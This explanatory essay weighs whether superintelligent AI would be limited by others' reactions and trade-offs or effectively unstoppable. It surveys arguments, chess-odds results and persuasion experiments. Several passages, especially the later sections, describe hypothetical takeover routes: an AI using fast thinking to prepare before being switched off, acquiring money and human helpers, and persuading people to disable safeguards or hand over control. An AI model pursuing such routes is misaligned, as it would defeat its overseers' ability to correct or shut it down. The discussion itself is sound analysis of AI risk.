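# Is the power of advanced AI limited by the world's reactions and trade-offs, or effectively unbounded?

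## What the two sides claim

Superintelligence usually means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of cognitive work. No AI on the market does this yet. People who study this possibility disagree about how much such a system could do in a world full of governments, companies, people and other machines with their own aims. One side expects it to be unstoppable in practice. The other expects it to face the same limits as any strong actor: rivals copy it or join forces against it, supplies run short, and fights lose more than they gain.

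The dispute involves both whether the power of such an AI has limits and whether those limits would protect people. Writers often treat these as one question, but an AI's power could have limits and still be enough to overwhelm people, just as a bear's limited strength is enough to overwhelm a hiker.

Both sides are arguing about systems that are already capable. As of December 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2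 Astra solve Zero Energy...* that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help, though there were no active defenders and the models started with some extra access. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between AI performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

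### The vocabulary

Capability is how well a system performs tasks when it has what the tasks require. A good cook in a stocked kitchen shows capability. Power is the ability to bring about what one wants in the world, including against opposition. A landlord who cannot cook may have more power than the cook, because the landlord can lock the kitchen. Superintelligence refers to capability. A superintelligence would outperform everyone at law, chemistry and persuasion by the sort of margin a pocket calculator has at arithmetic. The two camps disagree mainly about whether that margin would also give it power.

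A trade-off is a choice in which getting more of one thing means getting less of another. Working overtime, for example, leaves less time at home. Parties who each face trade-offs and watch one another can settle into an equilibrium, in which no party gains by changing its own conduct while the others keep to theirs. British drivers keep to the left, for example, and no single driver would gain by switching to the right. A counter-reaction is a response by others that reduces what an actor's moves achieve. If a café cuts its prices to fill its tables, for instance, a nearby café may cut its own, so the first attracts fewer extra customers.

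Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), imagines AI becoming very good at everything while counter-reactions keep outcomes almost unchanged. Advertising becomes far more effective, but resistance to it soon improves greatly too. Virtual prosecutors become extremely skilled, and so do the virtual defence lawyers they face. Companies attack and defend with their new strategies for a few rounds, then settle into a new equilibrium.

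"Decisive strategic advantage" is a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead, technological or otherwise, that is big enough for one actor to achieve "complete world domination", a phrase quoted from the book in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. How big the lead must be depends on the rest of the world. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than the ability to destroy, according to the same entry, since a dominant actor may also need to be safe from any attack, present or future.

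### Where the dispute comes from

The statistician I. J. Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay usually dated to 1965, by claiming that human survival depends on the early building of an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good's argument concerns how intelligent machines could become and includes no premise about what everyone else would be doing in the meantime.

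Bostrom argued that if a single project's AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, rivals would probably not have begun the same transition before the leader finished it. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already debated in 2008 whether one project could get that far ahead of the rest of the world. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of Grace's 2014 reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change would tend to produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such fast change, he saw little reason to think AI was exceptional. He noted that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a thousandfold rise in productivity, and would have only a modest fraction of world output after a ten-thousandfold rise.

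In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Michael Wulfsohn (2018) complained that one scenario, in which a single machine suddenly becomes all-powerful, dominated his thinking. He would have put its probability well under half, yet other futures felt less real to him. People might keep direct control of AI, for example, or the climb from human level to superintelligence might be slow. The future he came to think most likely, and to worry about most, was one where several world powers get advanced AI at about the same time, humans stay in charge, and today's institutions carry on with all their faults. He also admitted to a pull in the opposite direction, since he wanted the other futures to be likelier, partly because he felt better equipped to help in them. His account shows how easily a vivid possibility can crowd out others, but it is not evidence of how probable the god scenario is, and he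 still considered it a real possibility.

The argument intensified again in April 2025, when the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology". The essay likens AI to electricity, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), and faults both utopians and doomsayers for treating it as "akin to a separate species". Later that year Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, they write in a passage that Lawfare quotes, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Dean Ball, a policy writer whom the podcast Hidden Forces introduced in 2026 as OpenAI's incoming Head of Strategic Futures, has argued against such fears on the grounds that intelligence has limits. The critical essay *It's Time to Take Existential Risk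 from AI Seriously* summarises his case.

### Four claims of different strength

A good deal of this quarrel comes from readers hearing a stronger claim than the writer made. At least four are in circulation.

None of the authors above believes in an omnipotent AI, one that could do even what is physically impossible. In the online supplement *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that greater intelligence may not always translate into greater power and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. *Resources for Chapter 6* includes, among the objections they say their book answers, that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* nevertheless charges the pair with assuming that intelligence and speed turn directly into "omnipotent control". Kapoor and colleagues attribute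 the view that superintelligence is "all powerful" to many AI chief executives and, to their surprise, to some of the industry's strongest critics. The charge is wrong if taken literally, but Kapoor and colleagues mean something looser, that people in this camp treat questions about regulators, organisations and social habits as moot. That complaint can apply even to people who accept physical limits.

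Yudkowsky and Soares hold that advanced AI would be effectively unconstrained, in the sense that it would be subject to physical law but humans could not stop it. They titled the sixth chapter of their book "We'd Lose". There may be a lot of room between ordinary human ability and the limits set by physics. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* gives the example of Trevor Rainbolt, who did something most people would have called impossible when he correctly guessed that a photograph showing only blue sky was taken in Indonesia.

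Some argue that AI will give one actor, quite possibly a government, a decisive strategic advantage over its rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. It holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will keep control of it and be able to neutralise everyone else's defences easily. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues along these lines in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compares such a lead to the one the American-led coalition had in the Gulf War, when it lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He writes that the coalition's technological advantage was only better sensors, guided munitions, early stealth and the like, and that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive.

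This claim is distinct from the previous one, since either could be true without the other. A state could use AI that it fully controls to dominate its rivals. Alternatively, ten superintelligences could all be beyond human control but keep one another in check, so that none had a decisive strategic advantage.

Kapoor and colleagues make the mildest claim, that AI will be very powerful but held in check. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless somebody reforms them. Amadori and colleagues describe a broader family of views with the same core, which they call the replacement doctrine. It holds that AI will take over much of the work people do without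 overturning the economic and geopolitical order. They add that many experts hedge between doctrines, so a person named under one claim may not be fully committed to it.

### The argument that its power stays bounded

Most of the bounded case appears somewhere in Grace's essay. Put as premises, it runs:

1. Power needs more than intelligence. It also takes money, equipment, allies, legal standing and other people's trust.
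2. The marginal returns to intelligence diminish. That is, if intelligence keeps rising and everything else stays fixed, each further step achieves less.
3. Others react, and their counter-reactions take back part of what a strong actor gains.
4. Open conflict costs more than dealing with the other side.

If all four hold, a superintelligence would pursue its goals mostly through trade and persuasion, and would only partly achieve them.

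Grace suggests that AI systems might start out more intelligent than people but own no property, earn no wages, have no vote and be widely distrusted. She knows of no reason why their advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh people's advantages in wealth, political rights and trust.

Returns can diminish because a task has little headroom, meaning the best human performance is already close to the best possible. Nobody can beat a careful human at noughts and crosses, for example, and forks can hardly be improved. Returns can also diminish because of a bottleneck, a scarce input that limits progress even when other inputs are plentiful, as with the clinical trials. Grace guesses that headroom is large overall, but she argues that it varies by task and that no one has measured it for the tasks that matter.

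The Reason article argues that an AI has to interact with the world to learn about it, and that markets, societies and ecosystems all react when something acts on them. The AI would be one of many actors. Among states, the best-known form of reaction is balancing, in which rivals arm themselves or form alliances against the strongest state.

The premise about conflict depends on the others. Grace remarks that controlling the universe would help somewhat in finding romance, but that people looking for romance still don't attempt it because the downsides would be absurdly large. The downsides would presumably be smaller for an AI, but how much smaller depends on whether the rest of the world can still hurt it, and so on the premises about other inputs and about reaction. If those premises fail, the case for making deals with others gets much weaker.

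Grace calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but says she does not see how someone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### The argument that nothing human could stop it

The unbounded case also comes to four premises:

1. There is large headroom above the best humans.
2. Intelligence can obtain the other inputs it lacks.
3. Speed and copying let an AI outrun counter-reactions.
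4. An AI only has to exceed humanity. It does not have to come anywhere near the limits of the possible.

From these it follows that the limits on a superintelligence are real and would make no difference to the people in its way.

To show how much faster than brains machines could think, Yudkowsky and Soares compare transistors with neurons in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. They assume, generously to the brain, that the work of one neural spike takes 1,000 sequential transistor steps. A chip running at a billion steps a second would then do the work of a million spikes each second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. They offer this as an illustration of what physics permits, not as a forecast. The figure covers only thinking, and a mind that runs 10,000 times faster would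 still wait as long as anyone else for a cell culture to grow or a ship to arrive. Digital minds would also need no sleep and could copy themselves and swap experiences.

Advanced AI can get the missing inputs by earning or stealing money, persuading people, and designing machines. Amadori and colleagues describe a version of this argument among believers in dominance, who expect that if a shortage of computing power or energy holds back AI research, AI will ease it by speeding up the design and production of better chips.

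Yudkowsky and Soares can accept nearly every limit the bounded side lists, because their argument requires only that AI exceed humanity. They argue that nothing requires AI's limits to fall close to the human range. Human intelligence has plenty of limits, they observe, and it still put people on the Moon and left chimpanzees far behind. They also cite the Spanish conquistadors, who had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered and what Yudkowsky and Soares regard as relatively small advantages in technology and planning.

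That reply changes what each camp has to show. Both agree that intelligence has limits, so the bounded side must show that these take effect early enough, and at a low enough level of power, to leave people a say. The unbounded side must explain how an AI could turn thinking into money, machines and allies before the people who hold those things notice and object.

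## Is intelligence the same thing as power?

To explain how an AI might turn thinking into money, machines and allies, we first have to define "intelligence". One popular definition already includes having these resources.

### Three definitions

One definition of intelligence, often credited to the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If this is what the word means, a more intelligent AI is better at achieving its goals, which is roughly what it means to be more powerful. The claim that more intelligence brings more power is then true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried", and no experiment could count against it.

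In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalled being asked what intelligence is and giving more or less the definition above. The questioner replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel grants that all three are competent, but people who imagine a superintelligence do not imagine a better Trump. He concluded that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that by that definition Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

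Dean Ball defines intelligence more narrowly, as the ability to extract patterns from data. A geologist who is excellent at this might work out from a century of tremors that a town sits on a dangerous fault. Moving the town would still take a budget, a council vote and residents willing to leave.

The remaining definition of intelligence is performance on cognitive tasks, such as proving theorems or writing code. AI companies' benchmarks mostly measure this, and it is close to what "capability" means. Under this definition or Ball's, "a superintelligence would be powerful" is an empirical claim that requires evidence.

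Defenders of the goal-achieving definition can make it less circular by comparing agents that start from the same position. A brilliant prisoner would then count as more intelligent than a dull king, although the king has far more power. But with this change, we can no longer use the definition to predict who would win if an AI started with nothing and humanity started with everything, which is the case in dispute.

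Magnus Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, accuses writers on AI of using "intelligence" to mean both cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals, a confusion he thinks "does a lot of deceptive work". He criticizes an essay by Lukas Gloor that defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Gloor's evidence of progress is programs that mastered cognitive tasks such as Atari games and Go, but he uses the same word to draw a conclusion about which agents will have the power to shape the future.

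He distinguishes the senses by imagining that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would drive no faster and power stations would supply no more energy. People could start improving their machines, but most already run at 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so nobody could double their efficiency more than a couple of times.

The first half of this is convincing, since better thinking does not change the world until somebody acts on it. The second half is weaker. There is also little room to double the efficiency with which oxen turn feed into work, yet farming changed because people built tractors. Vinding would reply that building the new machines also takes energy and existing machines. That is true, but it limits how fast people could improve things more than how far they could improve them.

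### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They propose replacing intelligence with capability and power, and argue that what matters for AI's effects on the world is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People gained that ability largely by using tools, and AI is another tool. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who have AI to help them, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

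The distinction between intelligence and power is valid, but it does not by itself ensure that humans keep power. An elderly business owner who signs whatever the manager puts on the desk formally has all the power, while the manager supplies only capability. Who actually controls the business depends largely on whether the owner can still tell a bad contract from a good one and whether the manager is honest. A person supervising a far more capable AI would be in a similar position.

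The forecasters at the AI Futures Project object to a different part of the argument, the claim that nobody can rank intelligence on a single scale. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they answer it with a 2017 joke paper in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is not well defined either, since it is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, or whether a hot-air balloon has negative size. But a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, though there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Einstein.

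That seems right, and it answers the complaint about measurement. But the point about power still stands, because the pilot decides where the jumbo jet goes even though the jet is larger.

### Where people's power comes from

Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work together. Trump, for example, is powerful because the US government, which hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, gives him authority. If intelligence means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Physicists do not run the world, and Patel suspects extreme power may correlate more with height than with this kind of intelligence. He accepts that a digital mind could also have a politician's skills and drives. But companies make AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and he sees no strong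 link between getting better at those tasks and getting better at acquiring power.

It is hard to tell how much intelligence matters by looking only at the most powerful people, though. Intelligence could matter a great deal for becoming a contender for power and much less for which contenders succeed. Similarly, height does not distinguish great professional basketball players from average ones very well, because nearly everyone short was excluded before reaching that level. A reader of Patel's essay made a similar point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

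Grace also finds that intelligence has modest effects lower down the scale. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected representatives are only somewhat smarter than the people they represent. She doubts that humans are simply too alike for the effect to show, because people's performance at a given task often varies widely compared with the gap between mediocre performance and no skill at all.

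Intelligence seems to do much more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty and was buried in an unmarked grave. Patel argues that Britain nevertheless had many people like Trevithick, which helped it build a global empire. He also cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that IQ correlates only modestly with a person's income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. Patel's explanation is that smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can coordinate on projects as complicated as semiconductors. Some of the national correlation probably runs from wealth to IQ, because wealth also pays for schooling and nutrition, which raise test scores.

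Grace makes the same case without IQ scores. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from the knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built up. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, perhaps the most gifted scientist of his day, worked on it. So we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than any one person to match what a whole society can do.

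Another of Patel's readers raised a strong objection to comparing an AI with one person. The reader argued that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself, pass on memories and share what it has learned, with far fewer barriers than there are between an AI and a human. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing society's stored knowledge and at coordinating, which would make them at least as likely to outdo people as the usual argument supposes.

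A million copies of a brilliant engineer would still need the ironworks, ports and customers that Trevithick had in Britain, and at first people would own the ironworks and ports. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. This is less dramatic than the usual takeover story, but it may not be much better for people who hope to keep a say in what happens, since a firm can lose everything to ordinary competition.

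### Chess at a handicap

Chess offers a measure of how much skill can make up for a lack of resources, because a stronger player can start without some of the pieces. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points a game, with one point for a win and half for a draw. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76 per cent, and a lead of 600 points about 97 per cent.

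Sceptics about superintelligence used to cite the example of chess played at a handicap. By one common estimate, a pawn is worth around 200 Elo points, so a program rated 3500 should play like someone rated about 1500 without its queen. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then beat it almost every time.

In fast games this turned out to be wrong. Volunteers adapted the free chess program Leela Chess Zero to play humans while starting with fewer pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Leela started without its queen and each opponent started without only a knight. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who ran the bots on home computers, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. With three minutes a player and no added time, Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games. Kaufman then added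 a second per move. Even so, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14, and he had a losing record on his first day.

The full-queen handicap is harder for Leela. In one tally from a forum thread, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, the grandmaster Nikita Petrov had 21 wins, 15 draws and 79 losses playing black against Leela without its queen. Kaufman reported in the same thread on a survey of such games from spring 2025 that estimated how strong a human had to be to break even. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* covered three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players. For slow games, the best comparison is in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

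| What Leela gave up | Time for each player | Opponents | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Nakamura | Leela won 14–2 | Kaufman |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | Leela won 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Average rating 2714 | Leela won 39, drew 11, lost 9 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Average rating 2166 | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 | Leela Chess Zero |
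| Queen, for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Mostly international masters and grandmasters | Only Xiong finished ahead | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen | Bullet (about a minute) | Nakamura | Drawn match | Kaufman |
| Queen | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Players on the website Lichess | Humans broke even at an online rating of 2767, or 2607 if they moved first | Kaufman |

Leela's skill made up for a lot of missing material, largely because its opponents made mistakes. It often steered games into blocked positions where humans could not see how to win without giving back some of their advantage. Opponents who did beat it needed more than 70 moves on average.

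People make fewer such mistakes when they have time to think. Leela's results at rook odds corresponded to a rating of 2909 in blitz, which very few humans have ever reached, but only 2321 in slow games, which thousands of players could match. The difference is about 600 points, compared with a usual gap in quality between fast and slow chess of nearer 500. So how much missing material skill can make up for depends a great deal on how long the side with more pieces has to think.

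The pace of a conflict matters for the argument that AI would outrun people's counter-reactions. A large human advantage in resources might count for little if people had to respond in seconds, as in blitz chess, but it might be decisive if the AI had to wait months for factories and shipments while its opponents met to plan a response.

Patel would object to drawing any lessons from chess. He argues that games such as Go and Diplomacy distort our intuitions because their designers meant them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning, and the objection applies to chess as well. A chess player can move a rook without anyone's consent, but a general or a finance minister has to persuade people at every step, and some of them will refuse or leak the plan. In this respect chess overstates how much power intelligence gives. It also understates that power in one way, because Leela could recover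 its queen only by moving a pawn across the board, while an AI in the world could try to earn, borrow or steal what it lacked.

### Changing people's minds

If power depends on other people's cooperation, persuasion is the obvious way for an AI to gain that cooperation. Grace imagines AI systems that speak so movingly that people might willingly hand them power. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to help AI companies overcome obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Researchers can at least test how persuasive current systems are.

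*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that a system combining all the best methods would move opinion by about 16 points, or about 26 among people who began by disagreeing.

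Larger models were more persuasive, but not by much. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. If that trend held, doubling a 12-point effect through size alone would take more than seven more tenfold increases. Differences in the later stages of training mattered more, and GPT-4o beat models that were probably much larger. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best, although the models and instructions that persuaded best also tended to produce less accurate claims.

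These experiments did not show whether AI could beat people who are good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Persuaders from the general public shifted opinion by 4.7 points, professional fundraisers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though they had chosen the issues, had been paid to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

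The AI normally wrote almost 300 words at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the same researchers held it to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. These models' advantage therefore seems to come from delivering a lot of material quickly. There was no sign in this experiment that they had found arguments of a kind humans cannot match, though a future system might. Speed is already an advantage in text, but it would presumably help less in a meeting, where people can only listen so fast.

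Agreeing with a view also takes less effort than acting on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised. In the comparison with expert humans, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

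Most of this persuasive effect wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues returned to participants in the 2026 study five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In a follow-up on the donations after about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect.

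Takeover stories assume much more than this, such as an engineer disabling a safeguard or an official handing over control of something important, at serious personal risk. Participants in these experiments risked at most a few pounds or some unwanted emails. They were also paid for their attention, and nobody argued the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may not sit through long political arguments with a chatbot unless they are paid.

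The results may still understate the danger. Each conversation was with a stranger and lasted minutes, whereas some people now talk to the same chatbot every day, and nobody has measured what a year of that could do. An AI seeking accomplices could approach a great many people and concentrate on the few who responded, so it would not need to persuade the average person. The experiments also tested models available in 2025 and early 2026, which were far from superintelligent.

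A very persuasive AI might not itself benefit from its persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if both sides in a political contest had the best systems, much of the leverage could pass to the companies that build them, because those companies can decide which positions their models argue for.

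## The case that a far greater intelligence is effectively unconstrained

Persuasion is one of the skills that Yudkowsky and Soares count as intelligence. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, from the online supplement to their book, they agree that nerds do not run the world and that charismatic politicians often do better. But they use "intelligence" for whatever separates humans from mice, which includes moving a crowd to tears and aiming a rifle as well as doing physics. The machine they have in mind would be better at politics than any human. That would be a large advance, since the most striking results so far come from mathematics and programming. Their argument that nobody could stop such a machine has several steps, most of which go back to Yudkowsky's early essays or to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

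### Room above the best humans

Bostrom thought humans were probably nowhere near the upper limit of intelligence. The first species to start a technological civilisation is probably only just clever enough to do so, since a cleverer one would take longer to evolve. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction loosely adapted from Bostrom's book, adds that human brains may have stopped growing for reasons unrelated to any limit on intelligence. For example, a bigger head might not fit through the birth canal, a constraint that doesn't apply to computers.

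Alexander also thinks people picture the scale of intelligence wrongly. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from rat-like animals to chimpanzees, but only about five million from chimpanzees to humans. Ordinary variation between people then produced Einstein. He therefore suggests a scale that puts rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, the village idiot at 90 and Einstein at 100. A machine gaining two points a year would take 15 years to get from chimpanzee to village idiot, but only five more to reach Einstein. The numbers are invented, and the time evolution took is a poor guide to how far apart two minds are. Still, Go programs moved through the top of the human range at about this pace. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 one beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1.

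In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky tries to show how much more a mind could learn from the same evidence. He imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second. Over a month and a half they spell out 4,194,304 bits that form a single picture. A new picture then arrives every ten years. In the decades between them, scientists work out that the pictures show objects in a space of five dimensions, and the fifth picture looks almost exactly as they expected.

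Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. But considering a theory is much less than knowing it is true, and three frames of an apple would fit Newton's theory just as well. This does not undermine his more general point. He grants that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a given amount of data, but complains that people hear "bounded" and assume the bound is modest. A supernova's power is also bounded, but it is far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone nearby.

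*The Power of Intelligence*, an essay Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses why people find it hard to believe that a far greater intelligence would be effectively unconstrained. People can imagine a trip to Mars. But if someone promised them the trip, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers) and a cure for ageing, all from one source, it would sound wrong. Mathematics suits Yudkowsky's argument best, because a proof takes only thought, whereas testing a cure for ageing means waiting to see whether people age.

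How far an AI would surpass humans also depends on how well it can improve itself. Alexander imagines an AI that makes its first breakthrough in AI research after nine days and becomes 10 per cent faster with each breakthrough. The waits are then 9 days, 8.2, 7.4 and so on, so infinitely many breakthroughs would fit into 9 / (1 − 1/1.1) = 99 days. But if each breakthrough also takes 10 per cent more work than the last, the wait stays at nine days. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the return on reinvesting such gains in further improvement as the key issue.

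### Speed and copies

Suppose an AI thinks 50 times faster than a person, and a cabinet takes a week to decide whether to switch it off. The AI has 350 days of thinking time to prepare for the decision. A ten-minute phone call between two ministers gives it more than eight hours. If it thought 10,000 times faster than a person, as Yudkowsky and Soares think hardware would allow, it would have about 190 years in that week.

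In *That Alien Message*, humans think much faster than the aliens and eventually take over their world. This takes three alien days, which is half a billion years for the humans. They are therefore about 60 billion times faster than the aliens, which is six million times the 10,000-fold advantage that Yudkowsky and Soares give AI in their book. At 10,000 times human speed, three days would give an AI 82 years of thought, and at 50 times it would give five months. A person could plan a great deal in five months, but the story makes victory look easier than it would be at either speed.

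An AI that thinks 50 times faster than a human would still have to wait a week for a week-long laboratory test, and the wait would feel like 350 days. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes 72 minutes because the shopping takes an hour.

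If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. With *s* at 50, a project that is nine-tenths thinking goes about 8.5 times faster, and one that is half thinking goes almost twice as fast. Even infinitely fast thought would only raise these figures to 10 and 2. A discussion in the newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of a million AIs, each thinking 100 times faster than a person, trying to make a new rocket. They would finish the design very quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test the rocket.

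Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the balance between thinking and testing isn't fixed, because more thought can replace some tests. A fast thinker can look for the answer in old data, run many rough tests at once, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. Engineers took the last approach with GPS satellites, giving them two clock settings, one with Einstein's corrections and one without. People also test less when tests are expensive. They fix software by trial and error, but spend years getting a space probe right before launch.

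Their historical example, the Human Genome Project, supports their case less well. It was scheduled to take fifteen years and finished two years early, or about 13 per cent of the schedule, with most of the mapping done in the last two years using better methods. Clever people did remove the bottleneck, but it took them more than a decade. An AI might find the better methods much sooner, though how much sooner would depend on how many of them came from thinking and how many from having tried the worse ones.

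An advanced AI could be copied many times as well as run at high speed. Replying to the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, who doubted that a lone genius could do much, MIRI suggested imagining a data centre with an Einstein in every blade, one of the slim computers that fill its racks, so that a single rack would hold several villages of Einsteins. MIRI also estimated how much medical experience one system could pool. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years handles 100,000 visits, about as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A system that learned from one year of the service's records would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of practice.

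These numbers are why some people worry that even AI of human ability could take over. But identical copies would tend to make the same mistakes, so a million of them checking a plan may all miss the same flaw, whereas a million people would notice different ones.

### Money, helpers and unknown tools

Yudkowsky is impatient with people who ask where an AI would get money. He points out in the MIRI essay that humans started without money or guns and invented both, and that an AI would not need to invent either. According to MIRI, an internet connection is enough to trade shares, hire freelancers, rent computers and make phone calls. An AI could also pay people to do physical tasks, such as getting a cat into a carrier.

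Alexander offers Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, as a minimum for what a superintelligence could earn. Nakamoto posted a design on an internet forum, kept some of the currency and became a multibillionaire on paper. This shows that someone can turn an idea into a fortune without capital, but Nakamoto is a strange choice for a minimum, being the most successful of the many people who have launched currencies. The fortune also took years to grow because it depended on other people deciding the coins were worth having.

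A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, another session of the reading group on Bostrom's book, made a different objection, that earning or stealing money might transform a project run by nine men in a basement but would add little to a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. That is a good reason to doubt that a large project would suddenly speed up. It is less reassuring about an AI that wants resources its developers don't control, since that AI would start with little of its own even if its developers were rich.

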